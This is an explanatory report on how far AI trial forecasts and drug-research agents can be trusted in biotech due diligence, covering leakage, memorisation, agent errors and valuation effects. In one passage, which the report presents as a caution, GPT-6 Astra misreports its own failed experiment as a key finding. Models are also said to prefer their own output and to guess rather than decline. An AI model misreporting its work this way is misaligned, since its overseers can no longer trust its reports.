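The difference between the first two columns comes from a single field, enrolment. While a trial is being planned, its record shows how many patients the sponsor hopes to enrol, and once the trial has ended, it shows how many joined. A trial that stops early has usually enrolled fewer patients than planned, so the number reveals the outcome. The median enrolment was 296 in completed trials and 96 in those that stopped. Using this field is a form of data leakage, in which information about the result reaches a model that is supposed to predict it.

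ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of each record, so Fezzi could recover the planned enrolment figures. Dividing actual by planned enrolment, with no AI involved, ranked the trials with an AUC of 0.755, which was better than the tree achieved using all its fields. Planned enrolment alone, which is what a buyer would have in advance, scored 0.455, no better than guessing. When Fezzi withheld enrolment, the tree lost nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing, while the language models lost much less. Fezzi also compared the first and latest versions of the other fields and found that later edits had not measurably helped the language models.

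Investment records contain similar clues to outcomes. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) describes a tool for venture investors based on company profiles, some of which contained stock tickers, the names of major customers or wording written in hindsight. Serious leaks affected 4.3% of a test sample and were 1.8 times as common among the successful companies. After the developers removed the leaks, the tool's score on new companies fell from 0.616 to 0.536, but its score across both samples fell much less, from 0.661 to 0.630.

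### Trials that were already in the training data

Withholding enrolment does not help if a model was trained on text about the trial. To test this, Fezzi removed the title, registry number and enrolment from each record and asked the models to identify the trial. They returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of trials. That number can't be worked out from a trial's design, so the models must have memorised it. Asking them whether they recognised a trial was much less informative, because they answered yes for 89% to 99% of trials.

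The models also recalled many outcomes. When a model gave a definite outcome from memory, it was right 72% to 87% of the time. In a separate test, Fezzi gave the models only each trial's number and title and invited them to use what they remembered. All four models had AUCs within 0.016 of those they achieved with the full design minus enrolment. The endpoints, sponsor and eligibility criteria therefore added nothing measurable once a model had the trial's number and title.

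Some of this is legitimate forecasting. A title usually mentions the drug and the disease, so a model can draw on how similar drugs performed, which is the kind of knowledge a buyer wants. Claude still had an AUC of 0.819 on the 178 trials for which no model could produce the registry number. But a model may have memorized a trial's outcome without its registry number, so these trials don't rule out memorization either.

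To check whether a model relies on memory, researchers often group trials by the date their results appeared in the registry. They assume that such a model should do worse on the newest group. They may add a simple model that cannot memorise anything, to check whether the newer trials are just harder. Fezzi's models would have passed this test. Without enrolment data, Claude's AUC was 0.915 for trials with results posted by 2022 and 0.886 for those posted from 2025 on, while the AUC of the tree, which used the full record, fell from 0.789 to 0.550.

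Steady scores across the groups are false reassurance because results reach the registry late. In this sample, the median delay was 12 months after a trial's completion, and the results may already have appeared in a press release or conference talk by then. All 675 trials had finished collecting their main data before Claude's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and Claude could name 66% of the trials even in the newest group. The comparison included no unseen trials, so memory would produce steady scores too.

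The tree was also a poor control. Stopped trials in the oldest group had typically run for 22 months and enrolled 63 patients. In the newest group they had typically run for 38 months and enrolled 358 patients, more than the completed trials in that group, so low enrolment no longer revealed which trials had stopped. The tree did worse because it had lost this clue, so its decline can't be used to judge how hard the newer trials were to predict.

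### Trials that ended after training

For a fairer test, Fezzi gathered another 136 cancer trials whose registry status first became final on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's training cutoff. Of these, 35 had stopped. Each prompt used the last version of the record before the status changed, again without enrolment. Claude's AUC was 0.722 (95% confidence interval 0.636 to 0.804), and GPT-5.5's was 0.647. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude's lead over the tree was large but just short of statistical significance.

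Removing enrolment accounts for 0.024 of the fall from 0.923 to 0.722, and moving to the later trials accounts for the other 0.177. The second drop probably reflects both fewer remembered outcomes and a harder set of trials. The later trials were still listed as unfinished in late 2025, but sponsors can be slow to update a record. Of the 136 later trials, 27 had collected their main data before 2024, so some outcomes may have been public well before the status changed.

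Claude's training cutoff was later, in June 2026, so its training data could have included the outcomes of 93 of these trials. Fezzi used this to test whether memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5. If it did, the lead should be wider on those 93 trials than on the other 43, whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data. Instead, Claude led by 0.01 on the 93 and by 0.24 on the 43. Two comparisons involving Gemini, whose cutoff falls between the other two, showed the same pattern less clearly.

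This is good evidence that Claude's lead doesn't come merely from remembering results better. It is weaker evidence about how well Claude forecasts, because only nine of the 43 unseen trials had stopped. Claude's AUC across all 43 was 0.824, with an interval from 0.688 to 0.935, which is consistent with anything from modest to excellent forecasting.

### When a good ranking comes with bad probabilities

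DeepSeek's forecast was exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the 675 trials. It ranked the trials better than chance, but the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and DeepSeek's score of 0.223 was worse than the base rate's. Fezzi ran the same prompts six times on 150 of the trials, and for 21% of those the forecast switched between 0 and 100. Someone who ran the prompt only once on one of those trials would have seen a fully confident forecast, with no sign that another run might reverse it.

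Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from a model's past forecasts to actual outcomes, improved DeepSeek's Brier score to 0.148. The correction needs a set of known outcomes, which a buyer with a handful of deals will not have. Averaging the four models' forecasts was not a reliable fix either, because the average ranked the trials less well than Claude did alone.

Fezzi's models predicted whether a trial would be completed, not whether the drug worked, and that matters even more than their calibration. Sponsors stop trials for many reasons. They cited efficacy or futility for only 15.7% of the 434 stopped trials in the full dataset, compared with 28.1% for trouble recruiting patients, 16.6% for business, funding or administrative reasons, and 8.3% for safety. For the rest, they gave no reason or one that was hard to classify. A trial that ran to its planned end and showed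 that the drug was useless still counted as completed. Such results are common. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepImagine* that about half of 14,451 recent Phase II and Phase III drug trials with posted results had missed their main objectives.

Fezzi also rescored the forecasts after dropping every stopped trial for which efficacy or futility was not a stated reason. Claude, the model with the best ranking, had an AUC of 0.931, slightly higher than before, though it could have memorised these trials. But 94% of the remaining trials had been completed, so a constant forecast based on the older trials had a Brier score of only 0.057. Claude's score was worse, at 0.089, until Fezzi corrected its probabilities.

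### Live questions about endpoints

CT Open comes closer to answering a buyer's question. Wang and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and the publisher Elsevier, designed it as a forecasting contest with four rounds a year. Entrants can use any method and data, and they submit predictions before a three-month window opens. The organisers then score only the trials that had no public results before the window and reported usable results during it, so a model cannot have memorised the results.

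Most questions ask whether a treatment will be significantly better than its comparator on a stated measure. Others ask whether the trial will meet an endpoint at all, and a few ask whether the treatment will be better, worse or no different.

Proving that a trial's result was not yet public takes work. CT Open's software searches the web, news, company statements and medical databases for any earlier mention, including partial results. The team then checked 50 trials by hand, spending two to four hours on some, and confirmed that 49 had no earlier public results. They removed the other trial from the test after finding a blurry photograph of a conference poster in a LinkedIn post by the trial's lead investigator. A buyer who tests a forecasting tool on past trials and checks only whether the registry had posted results would miss such leaks.

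The first live round closed to entries on 31 May 2026, with scores due in September. The published scores come from two practice sets that Wang and colleagues assembled after the trial results were out. The winter set covers results that first appeared after January 2025, and the summer set covers those that first appeared after August 2025. A model may therefore have seen some of the results in training, depending on its training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5's cutoff was the end of August 2025, so it could have seen the winter results. It beat both o3-mini and GPT-5 on four of six measures in the winter set and trailed both on four in the summer set, which is consistent with some help from memory but could also be chance.

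The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers, so a model cannot score well by always giving the more common answer. Guessing on a yes-or-no question scores about 50.

| Method | Better than comparator? Winter | Better than comparator? Summer | Endpoint met? Winter | Endpoint met? Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
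| Random forest | 55.4 | 55.9 | 66.6 | 65.6 |
| Simple neural network | 54.2 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini | 68.1 | 72.5 | 68.4 | 59.8 |
| o3-mini with similar trials | 69.2 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 59.1 |
| o3-mini as a search agent | 67.5 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 65.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 53.7 |

The language models were clearly useful for comparing a treatment with its alternative. The simple models were steadier at predicting whether a trial would meet its endpoint, and GPT-5 and Claude were close to chance on those questions in summer. Some of the change in scores between seasons is noise, because the test had only about 80 endpoint questions in winter and 145 in summer. Still, a buyer who chose o3-mini given similar trials for its excellent winter score would have seen that score fall by nearly 18 points in summer. These language models date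 from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

When retrieval made an answer worse, Wang and colleagues found that the model had usually retrieved relevant trials but misjudged how they differed from the trial it was predicting. For example, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, used a trial called MARVEL to predict another called MIRACLE, which was enrolling the subgroup of patients that MARVEL had excluded. The citation would have looked sound in a due diligence file, and a reviewer would have had to compare the two trials' eligibility criteria to see the problem.

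### Models built for the task

DeepImagine has the highest published score on CT Open's questions about whether a treatment will beat its comparator. Zheng and colleagues, largely the same team, designed it to address the difficulty of adjusting for such differences between trials. It starts with a past trial whose result is known. A language model estimates how that result would change if the trial had the new trial's number of patients, then if it also had the new treatment, and finally if it also used the new endpoint. DeepImagine repeats this from seven past trials for the treatment group and for the comparator group, averages the estimates for each group, and compares the two averages.

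On 701 questions from the summer set, GPT-5 scored 79.0 with this method, compared with 72.4 when it received the same past trials and answered in one step. The best conventional model scored 70.8. HINT, SPOT and LIFTED, three well-known purpose-built models, scored below 60, although Zheng and colleagues had to adapt them to a question they were not designed for. With one past trial as the starting point, making the three changes in any other order lowered GPT-5's score by three to five points. The team has not published scores for the winter set, where some of CT Open's other results were quite different.

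AutoCT's results are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues tested it on the approval task in TrialBench, the collection of trial datasets used for the Nanjing system, and compared its AUC for each trial phase with published scores for other models.

| Model | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 0.576 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| SPOT | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.711 |
| TrialBench's own model | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
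| AutoCT | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

The rows do not support a firm ranking, because AutoCT was tested on only 100 trials per phase, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, and HINT and SPOT were tested on an older set of trials. AutoCT's agents may read only documents published before a trial began. This is a sensible guard against leakage, but it does not stop the model from using what it has already memorised. The agents start from the trial's registry number, and Fezzi's results suggest that a number and a title can be enough for a language model to recall the outcome. AutoCT runs on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model than any Fezzi tested, so it may have memorised less, but Liu and colleagues did not report a check.

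Headline figures can also make a model look better than it is. Nanjing University reports F1 scores above 0.7 on 11 of TrialBench's 14 yes-or-no tasks, but if 60% of the cases in a task are positive, a model that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.75.

At least one trial-outcome study reports a Brier score, though Fezzi knew of none. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Doane, 2025) is a doctoral project on neuroscience trials that Doane's employer, the drug company Biogen, helped to fund. Doane trained a biomedical language model on registry records from before 2019 and tested it on later trials. The AUC was 0.74 and the Brier score 0.185. Doane calculates that the squared error was 40% lower than industry benchmark rates would give.

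The forecasts were weakest in Phase II, where most programmes fail and a buyer would gain most from a good forecast. The Brier score was 0.238 in Phase II, barely better than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time, compared with 0.163 in Phase I and 0.155 in Phase III. AutoCT was also weakest in Phase II. Doane points out that registry text cannot show how well a drug performed in its earlier trials, which an expert with access to the data would consider first.

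Companies already sell trial forecasts to drugmakers and to buyers valuing acquisition targets. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters report, describes BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that simulates how virtual patients would respond to a drug. In July 2026, the company predicted that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, would bring no significant benefit. The late-stage trial missed its goal in September, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value. BioinvestGPT sent Reuters forecasts for several prominent trials before the results came out, and five out of six were correct.

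Giving forecasts to an outsider in advance rules out both leakage and memory. The time stamps on forecasts from Formation Bio's Delphi do too, if nobody can alter them later. But six trials are too few to show much skill, since someone tossing a coin would get at least five right about one time in nine.

### A model that works in one trial may fail in the next

Even a test free of leakage and memory may not show how a model will perform on a different kind of case. The clearest demonstration comes from models that predict which patients will improve, rather than whether a whole trial will succeed. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from 1,513 patients in five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The trials were unusually comparable because they all compared a drug with a placebo, used the same symptom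 scale and measured patients after four weeks.

Chekroud and colleagues trained a model on each of five trials to predict which patients would reach remission. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on patients who reached remission and its accuracy on those who did not. Random guessing scores 0.50. The models averaged 0.72 on the patients they were trained on, 0.60 when the researchers held back a tenth of a trial's patients at a time for testing, and 0.54 on patients from the other trials. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth did no better.

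The study suggests three explanations. The patients may have differed in ways that the data did not record, the trials may not have collected the information that matters, or the results may have depended on local details such as how each trial recruited people. All three can apply to a company that buys drug assets. A model trained mostly on cancer drugs from large companies may be little use for forecasting a small company's first drug for a rare disease. The study covered only one illness and fairly simple models, so it is a reason for caution but does not measure how well trial forecasters perform.

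Other parts of medicine show a similar pattern. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia*, a systematic review, found only one model that had been tested on truly external data. Its AUC was 0.654, while the AUCs of models tested only internally ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. One study in the review reported a perfect 1.000, which the reviewers dismissed as almost certainly an artefact. A buyer should be just as suspicious of a forecasting tool with a near-perfect record on past trials.

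### What a buyer can use

The cleanest tests support using forecasts to decide which assets to examine first, although how much an AUC of 0.72 improves a shortlist also depends on the base rate. CT Open suggests that language models can also help judge whether a treatment will beat its comparator. Neither study shows that a model would do better than the people who now make these judgements.

A forecast of whether a trial will finish is most useful for planning around recruitment, the timing of the data and the company's cash needs. It should not be used as the probability of success in a valuation. If a trial has a 90% chance of finishing, and the drug has a 40% chance of meeting its primary endpoint if the trial finishes, the chance of a positive result is 36%. Using 90% instead would make the asset's expected value 2.5 times the correct figure.

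Before using any forecast, a buyer needs to know which event it predicts, and whether the inputs and the model's training data both predate the outcomes in the seller's test. For Phase II, the published evidence gives little reason to move far from the base rate because of a model's forecast alone. The drug's own earlier results are often in the data room and unavailable to a model that uses only public records.

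## What do AI research agents miss or get wrong in an investment file?

Most of a due diligence file consists of facts rather than forecasts. It covers which rival drugs exist, who owns them, how far each has progressed and what its trials found. AI agents now gather much of this material. Bioptic, a San Francisco company that sells such an agent to investors, has published two tests of how well they do it. In both, the agents missed relevant drugs, and some of the lists with the fewest wrong entries left out many of them.

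Overlooking a competing treatment can be expensive. Since January 2025, the EU has assessed new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, jointly for all member states, comparing each with alternative treatments. Previously, each country decided for itself. A developer that overlooked an alternative may have tested its drug against the wrong comparator, which can now hurt the drug's price and sales across the whole EU.

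### From a disease to a list of rivals

An analyst gives Bioptic's agent an indication, the disease a drug is meant to treat, and asks for every competing drug. *LLM-Based Agents for Competitive Landscape Mapping in Drug Asset Due Diligence* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova et al., 2025) describes how the agent answers.

Bioptic's agent starts with a search, which a language model runs in 12 cycles. In each cycle, the model reviews what it has found so far, writes up to 20 new queries and reads the results. It then records the drug names and supporting facts in a short summary, because long notes make its later work worse. A version with 30 cycles and no summaries produced lists on which only 69.5% of the drugs were right. Bioptic's best version runs the whole search three times and merges the lists.

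Before a search result counts as evidence, the software checks that the web address works and that the quoted passage, or a close match, appears on the page. Important claims need two independent sources, and copies of the same press release count as one source.

The next step is matching names, because one drug may have a laboratory code, a generic name, several brand names and different spellings in other languages, and no single dictionary covers them all. In one set of opioid safety reports, the FDA reduced 7,892 different entries to 92 ingredients, which took several database look-ups and manual editing. Bioptic uses a language model to decide whether two names refer to the same drug, as the brand name Utrogestan and the generic name progesterone do.

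The agent then fills in each drug's attributes, such as its target, mechanism, stage of development and owner. Finally, a second language model checks the list by running three rounds of web searches on each drug. It keeps the drug if it finds clinical trials or an approval for the same disease. If there have been no trials, it looks for a relevant mechanism backed by laboratory work. It rejects mixed-up identifiers and technology platforms with no specific drug.

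This checker had an F1 of 88% against experts' labels, so it sometimes passes an incorrect entry or deletes a correct one. It also cannot add drugs that the search missed.

### Agreement with one fund's analysts

Vinogradov and colleagues tested the agent against experts' lists of competitors, taken from 73 due diligence memos that a private biotech venture fund had written between 2019 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the competitors for each disease. After merging duplicates such as "NHL" and "Non-Hodgkin lymphoma", they had 105 indications. The main test used the 50 that the memos had mentioned most recently.

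| System | Recall, after the checker's deletions | Recall, full list | Precision, full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioptic's agent | 83% | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 65% | 67.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 63.6% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity Labs | 60% | 62.9% | 86.5% |

Vinogradov and colleagues caution against comparing the first column directly with the other two, because the test conditions differed. Within the full lists, OpenAI's tool had the highest precision of the four but still missed about a third of the drugs that the fund's analysts had named. Someone who checked every entry on its lists would have found few mistakes but would not have learned that drugs were missing.

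o3-pro, a model with no web access, recovered 67% of the rivals, slightly more than either general research tool, so many of the rivals must have been well known enough to appear in its training data. Other models without web access also did badly on the diseases where o3-pro did badly, while recall dropped much less for agents that searched in repeated steps. A buyer has most to gain from an agent on these obscure diseases, but the average over all 50 diseases partly hides that advantage.

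The 83% measures agreement with past analysts, not completeness. Vinogradov and colleagues acknowledge that the fund's lists are incomplete and reflect its own view of what counts as a competitor. A drug that both the analysts and the agent missed does not lower the score. Bioptic's agent also found relevant drugs that were not in the memos, and the fund's analysts accepted them as correct and useful, but the study does not report how many. Language models did much of the grading. One decided whether the drug names matched, and Bioptic's own checker supplied the precision figures.

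Vinogradov and colleagues report that, at one venture fund, the time an analyst took to complete a competitive analysis fell from about 2.5 days to about 3 hours. They call this a 20-fold improvement, which is correct if each day is counted as 24 hours. In eight-hour working days, 2.5 days is 20 hours, and the improvement is a little under sevenfold. They do not say how many analyses they timed or how much of the three hours the analysts spent checking.

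### Drugs announced in other languages

The memos covered drugs that a venture fund had already noticed. *Hunt Globally* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with drugs that are difficult to find in English-language sources.

Each test request was written to match a drug already chosen as the answer. To find the drugs, agents read local biotech news in ten regions, including China, Japan, Korea and Brazil, and collected 1,255 drug announcements. Removing invalid entries and widely publicised drugs left 798. For each drug selected from these, a language model wrote a request without using the drug's name or any other obvious clue, basing the wording on 48 real requests from investors. One request was for all drugs aimed mainly at a protein called LAT1, in any disease and at any stage. Experts checked and edited the final set of 22 requests, each paired with one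 known drug.

Bioptic's newer agent searches in English and Chinese at the same time. It divides a request into narrower lines of enquiry, such as hepatitis B drugs of one chemical type that appear in Japanese or Taiwanese trial registries. Each line earns a reward equal to its precision multiplied by the number of new, valid drugs it adds. A line that returns 40 drugs, of which 10 are valid and 8 of those are new, earns 0.25 × 8, or 2. A line that returns 10 drugs, of which 8 are valid and 6 of those are new, earns 0.8 × 6, or 4.8. The software chooses what to search next by giving each line a score:

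score = W/N + 1.2 × √(log P / N)

W is the line's total reward so far, N is how often the software has tried it, and P is how often the software has tried the broader line this one came from. The first term favours lines that have produced results, and the second favours lines that the software has rarely tried. As in the earlier agent, a second model decides which drugs are valid. If that model wrongly rejects an unfamiliar type of drug, the line that led to the drug receives less reward, and the software may switch to other lines.

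| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioptic's agent | 73.0% | 87.7% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 63.6% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 54.5% | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.4% | 64.8% | 46.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.9% | 48.1% | 44.2% |

Recall is the share of the 22 requests for which the known drug appeared on the list. Bioptic's agent found about 16 of the drugs and Gemini 3.1 Deep Think found 14. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval for Bioptic's recall is roughly 52% to 87%. Newer general models have come out since the test.

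Most of the lead in F1 comes from precision. If Bioptic's agent had found only 14 of the drugs and kept the same precision, its F1 would still have been about 74%. But a language model graded precision, and experts who audited the matches it accepted agreed with only 88% of them. The description of that audit mentions no check of the matches the model rejected. Vinogradov and colleagues also indicate that they tuned the agent's own checker in the same way as the grader, which probably helped the agent meet the grader's standard.

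The team repeatedly gave GPT-5.2 its own list and told it to find more drugs, but this did not solve the problem. The gains soon levelled off, apparently because the model returned to similar sources. A buyer who keeps asking a tool for more until it returns nothing new therefore can't assume that the list is complete.

### Sorting the errors by how a reviewer could notice them

The table runs from the errors that are usually easiest to detect to the hardest.

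| Error | What the reviewer sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entry | A drug or result with plausible details | Failing to find it in any registry, patent or company document |
| Source that does not support the claim | A statement with a working link | Reading the linked passage |
| Confused drug names | One drug listed twice, or two drugs' data under one name | Comparing codes, owners and chemical structures |
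| Stale status | A statement that used to be true | A newer registry entry or company announcement |
| Overlooked key finding | An accurate summary without the result that matters | Reading the original data |
| Omission | Nothing | A separate search |

*Invented entries* are more likely when a model guesses instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate overall. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October 2026, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

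Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the remaining 40 wrongly, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 questions. If the second answers only 4% of them wrongly, it gives about two wrong answers. A buyer who chooses a model from a general ranking could easily miss this difference. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and avoiding wrong guesses for only 5%. These rates do not show how many invented drugs will appear in a file, because a diligence agent can look things up. But searches for obscure drugs often find little, and a model that tends to guess is then more likely to invent the missing details.

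*Unsupported claims* can pass an automatic source check. Bioptic's software confirms that a quoted passage exists, but the passage may concern a different group of patients or an earlier version of the drug. In the CT Open example, the MARVEL trial was real and relevant, but it had excluded the patients the new trial was enrolling. Deciding whether a passage justifies the conclusion may take a specialist.

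*Confused names* can make a list of competing drugs too long or too short. If the agent treats two names for one drug as separate products, the market looks more crowded than it is. If it merges two different drugs, it drops a rival from the list and may credit that drug's trial results to the other. The agents that collected local news for the 2026 test also listed some misspelled names and some names of technology platforms or initiatives rather than drugs. In the 2025 test, web checks confirmed only 79% of the alternative names that one version of Bioptic's agent supplied, and 78% of those from OpenAI Deep Research.

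*Stale status* is harder to spot because the source may well support the claim. For example, databases still listed the cancer drug BMS-986406 in Phase I after its owner had dropped it from its pipeline. In the 2025 test, the same version of Bioptic's agent gave an acceptable stage of development for 92% of drugs, and OpenAI's tool did so for 84%. But the grading accepted any stage at or beyond the most advanced one in the memo, so it would have caught an entry that lagged behind the memo but not one that overstated a drug's progress.

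The same test showed that an otherwise correct entry can leave out a lot. Both systems covered 61% of the memos' statements about how the drugs worked. Bioptic's agent listed 43% of the other diseases for which companies were developing each drug, while OpenAI's tool listed 14%. The missing diseases matter to a buyer because a safety problem in one disease may affect the drug's prospects in another.

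*Overlooked key findings* can result from poor judgement as well as failed retrieval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to rely on a model to review its own file.

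In an earlier round of tests, one model made a mistake that would be serious in a diligence file. Each model had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with no human help and about as much background as a new employee would receive (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An agent reading drug data would make the same kind of mistake if it concluded that a drug did not work when the trial had used too low a dose.

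Epoch's tasks did not involve drugs, so the scores are only a rough guide to diligence work. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. That would favour having agents extract doses and endpoints and leaving specialists to decide which results matter. They also point out that a person still has to find and fix each mistake in even a useful draft, which reduces the time saved.

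*Omissions* are the hardest errors to notice because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. Specialists can check quickly by writing down the rival drugs they already know before they open the agent's list. If the agent missed two out of ten, it has probably missed others. This test tends to overstate how complete the agent's list is, though, because the drugs that specialists know are often the easiest to find.

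Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many drugs both missed. Suppose one search finds 30 relevant drugs, another finds 25, and 20 drugs appear on both lists. The first search found 20 of the second's 25, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all relevant drugs, there are about 38 in total. The two searches together found 35, so they missed about three. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent. Two agents that read the same English news will miss the same drugs, and the estimated total will be too low. The second search should use different material, such as local-language registries, patents or the contacts of someone who works in the field.

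### How a factual error reaches the price

Some developers also want agents to turn the file into a valuation. *Beyond Cash Flows* (Fang, 2026) proposes a team of agents for biotech companies that have no revenue. The first group reads trial data and estimates the chance of success at each stage, giving its reasons and confidence. A valuation agent combines those chances with the expected costs and payoffs to produce a range of values. Other agents adjust for conditions on the mainland Chinese, Hong Kong and US stock markets and limit the size of any one investment. A final agent weighs the conflicting views and recommends how much to invest, and a human manager decides.

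Nobody has tested this design, and Fang does not disclose the weights it would use. Fang's evidence is a biotech fund that returned 127% in 16 months, while its benchmark returned 51%. Fang managed the fund without these agents, so its return may reflect Fang's judgement but is not evidence that agents could reproduce that judgement.

A simplified example shows what happens when the first group gets a fact wrong. Suppose a drug is about to enter Phase II. The trial will cost $30 million, and if the drug passes, Phase III will cost another $120 million. An approved drug would be worth $1 billion. At Citeline's success rates of 28%, 55% and 92%, the chance of approval is 14.2%. Ignoring the cost of the regulator's review and the time value of money, the calculation is:

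0.142 × $1 billion − $30 million − 0.28 × $120 million ≈ $78 million

Now suppose the agent missed a competing drug that would reduce the value of an approved product by 30%, to $700 million. The trials cost the same as before, so that 30% reduction cuts the value of the drug being priced by more than half from the first estimate, to about $36 million.

The error is even larger if the agent instead confuses the drug with a similar one that has already passed Phase II. The valuation then leaves out the cost and risk of that phase and rises from $78 million to $386 million.

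Giving a range, as Fang recommends, does not necessarily help. If the valuation agent varies the chance of passing Phase II from 23% to 33%, it reports a value between $59 million and $97 million. The correct value, $36 million, is outside that range because the range accounts for uncertainty about the trial but not about the list of competitors.

Fang argues that separate agents make such errors easier to trace than a single model would. A reviewer can follow the price back to the success probability, and then to the scientific assessment behind it. Separate agents also keep disagreements visible. If one agent rates the science highly and another gives the drug a low chance of regulatory approval, the final agent can send the question back for more work instead of averaging the two assessments.

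Both advantages depend on a person or an agent noticing a problem. A missing competitor may cause no disagreement among later agents, because they all work from the same incomplete list. If the investment fails, the record of the agents' reasoning can still show where the mistake entered, but only after the buyer has paid.

A committee can decide which facts to check first by changing each one in turn and recalculating the price. In this example, an error in the drug's stage of development or the list of competitors changes the price far more than a modest error in the cost of Phase II. A specialist should confirm those two facts from original sources before anyone discusses the price.

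## When do AI rankings of molecules fail, and how have AI-selected drugs fared in trials?

A diligence file may include a model's prediction that an untested compound will dissolve well or bind tightly to its target. There is no original source to check such a prediction against, so only a laboratory can confirm it. These predictions influence which molecules a company makes, and so which drugs it can later offer to a buyer. They become unreliable when a project moves away from the chemistry the model learned from. Even an accurate prediction about a molecule doesn't show that acting on its target will help patients, and trials of AI-selected drugs give little sign so far that AI predicts this better than older methods.

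### How several predictions become one score

A drug has to bind to its target, dissolve, get into the body, stay there long enough and do little harm elsewhere. Software usually predicts each property with a separate model trained on laboratory measurements of other compounds. The software then combines the predictions into one score and uses it to rank the molecules.

*From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, an agent called MAGI built by a team from AstraZeneca and the chipmaker AMD's AI laboratory. MAGI sets a project's goals, generates and scores molecules, and changes its approach as results come in. One test project sought a compound that blocks factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. The compound had to bind at a concentration of about 3 nanomoles per litre or less, dissolve to at least 50 micromoles per litre, and have a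 weight and fat solubility within set ranges.

MAGI converts each prediction into a desirability, d, from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (as good as the project needs). The overall score is a weighted geometric mean:

D = (d₁^w₁ × d₂^w₂ × …)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + …))

Each w is the weight of one property. Suppose one molecule has desirabilities of 0.9 for potency, 0.8 for solubility and 0.1 for permeability (how easily it crosses cell layers), while another has 0.6 for all three. Both have an ordinary average of 0.6, but with equal weights the formula gives the first molecule 0.42 and the second 0.6, because high potency cannot make up for very low permeability. Some requirements, such as a maximum molecular weight, are pass-or-fail rules outside the formula.

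A buyer who sees only D cannot tell how the developers chose the weights or which properties they left out. MAGI's seven general models cover water solubility, fat solubility, permeability and how readily cells pump a compound back out. None of them predicts toxicity, so a molecule could score well and still be dangerous. Other companies do model particular safety problems. *Evolving Drug Discovery* (Kazimi, 2026) reports that Nimbus Therapeutics, which Kazimi runs, built a model of compounds' acidity in nine days to solve a problem with hERG, a heart channel that drugs can block, dangerously disturbing the heartbeat.

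### Errors outside the applicability domain

A model's applicability domain is the range of cases similar enough to its training data for its predictions to be reliable. MAGI's general models learned from 156,797 molecules. Predictions for close relatives of those molecules can draw on patterns that appeared many times in the training data, but the models apply the same patterns to unfamiliar structures, where those patterns may not hold.

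MAGI checks for this by measuring a new molecule's similarity to the training molecules in two ways, and the molecule must pass both. Llompart and colleagues set each threshold so that about 5% of a sample of one million catalogue compounds would fall below it. They warn that a pass does not give the probability that a prediction is right. A check on structure also does not show whether the project's target value is outside the training range. For example, a molecule can pass even though the goal is to make it more soluble than any training molecule.

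The damage to a ranking depends on the type of error. If every prediction is too high by the same amount, the order is still correct, but some molecules will wrongly appear to meet the target value. If the predictions are all too close to the average, the best molecules look ordinary. If the predicted order has little to do with the real one, the ranking is useless.

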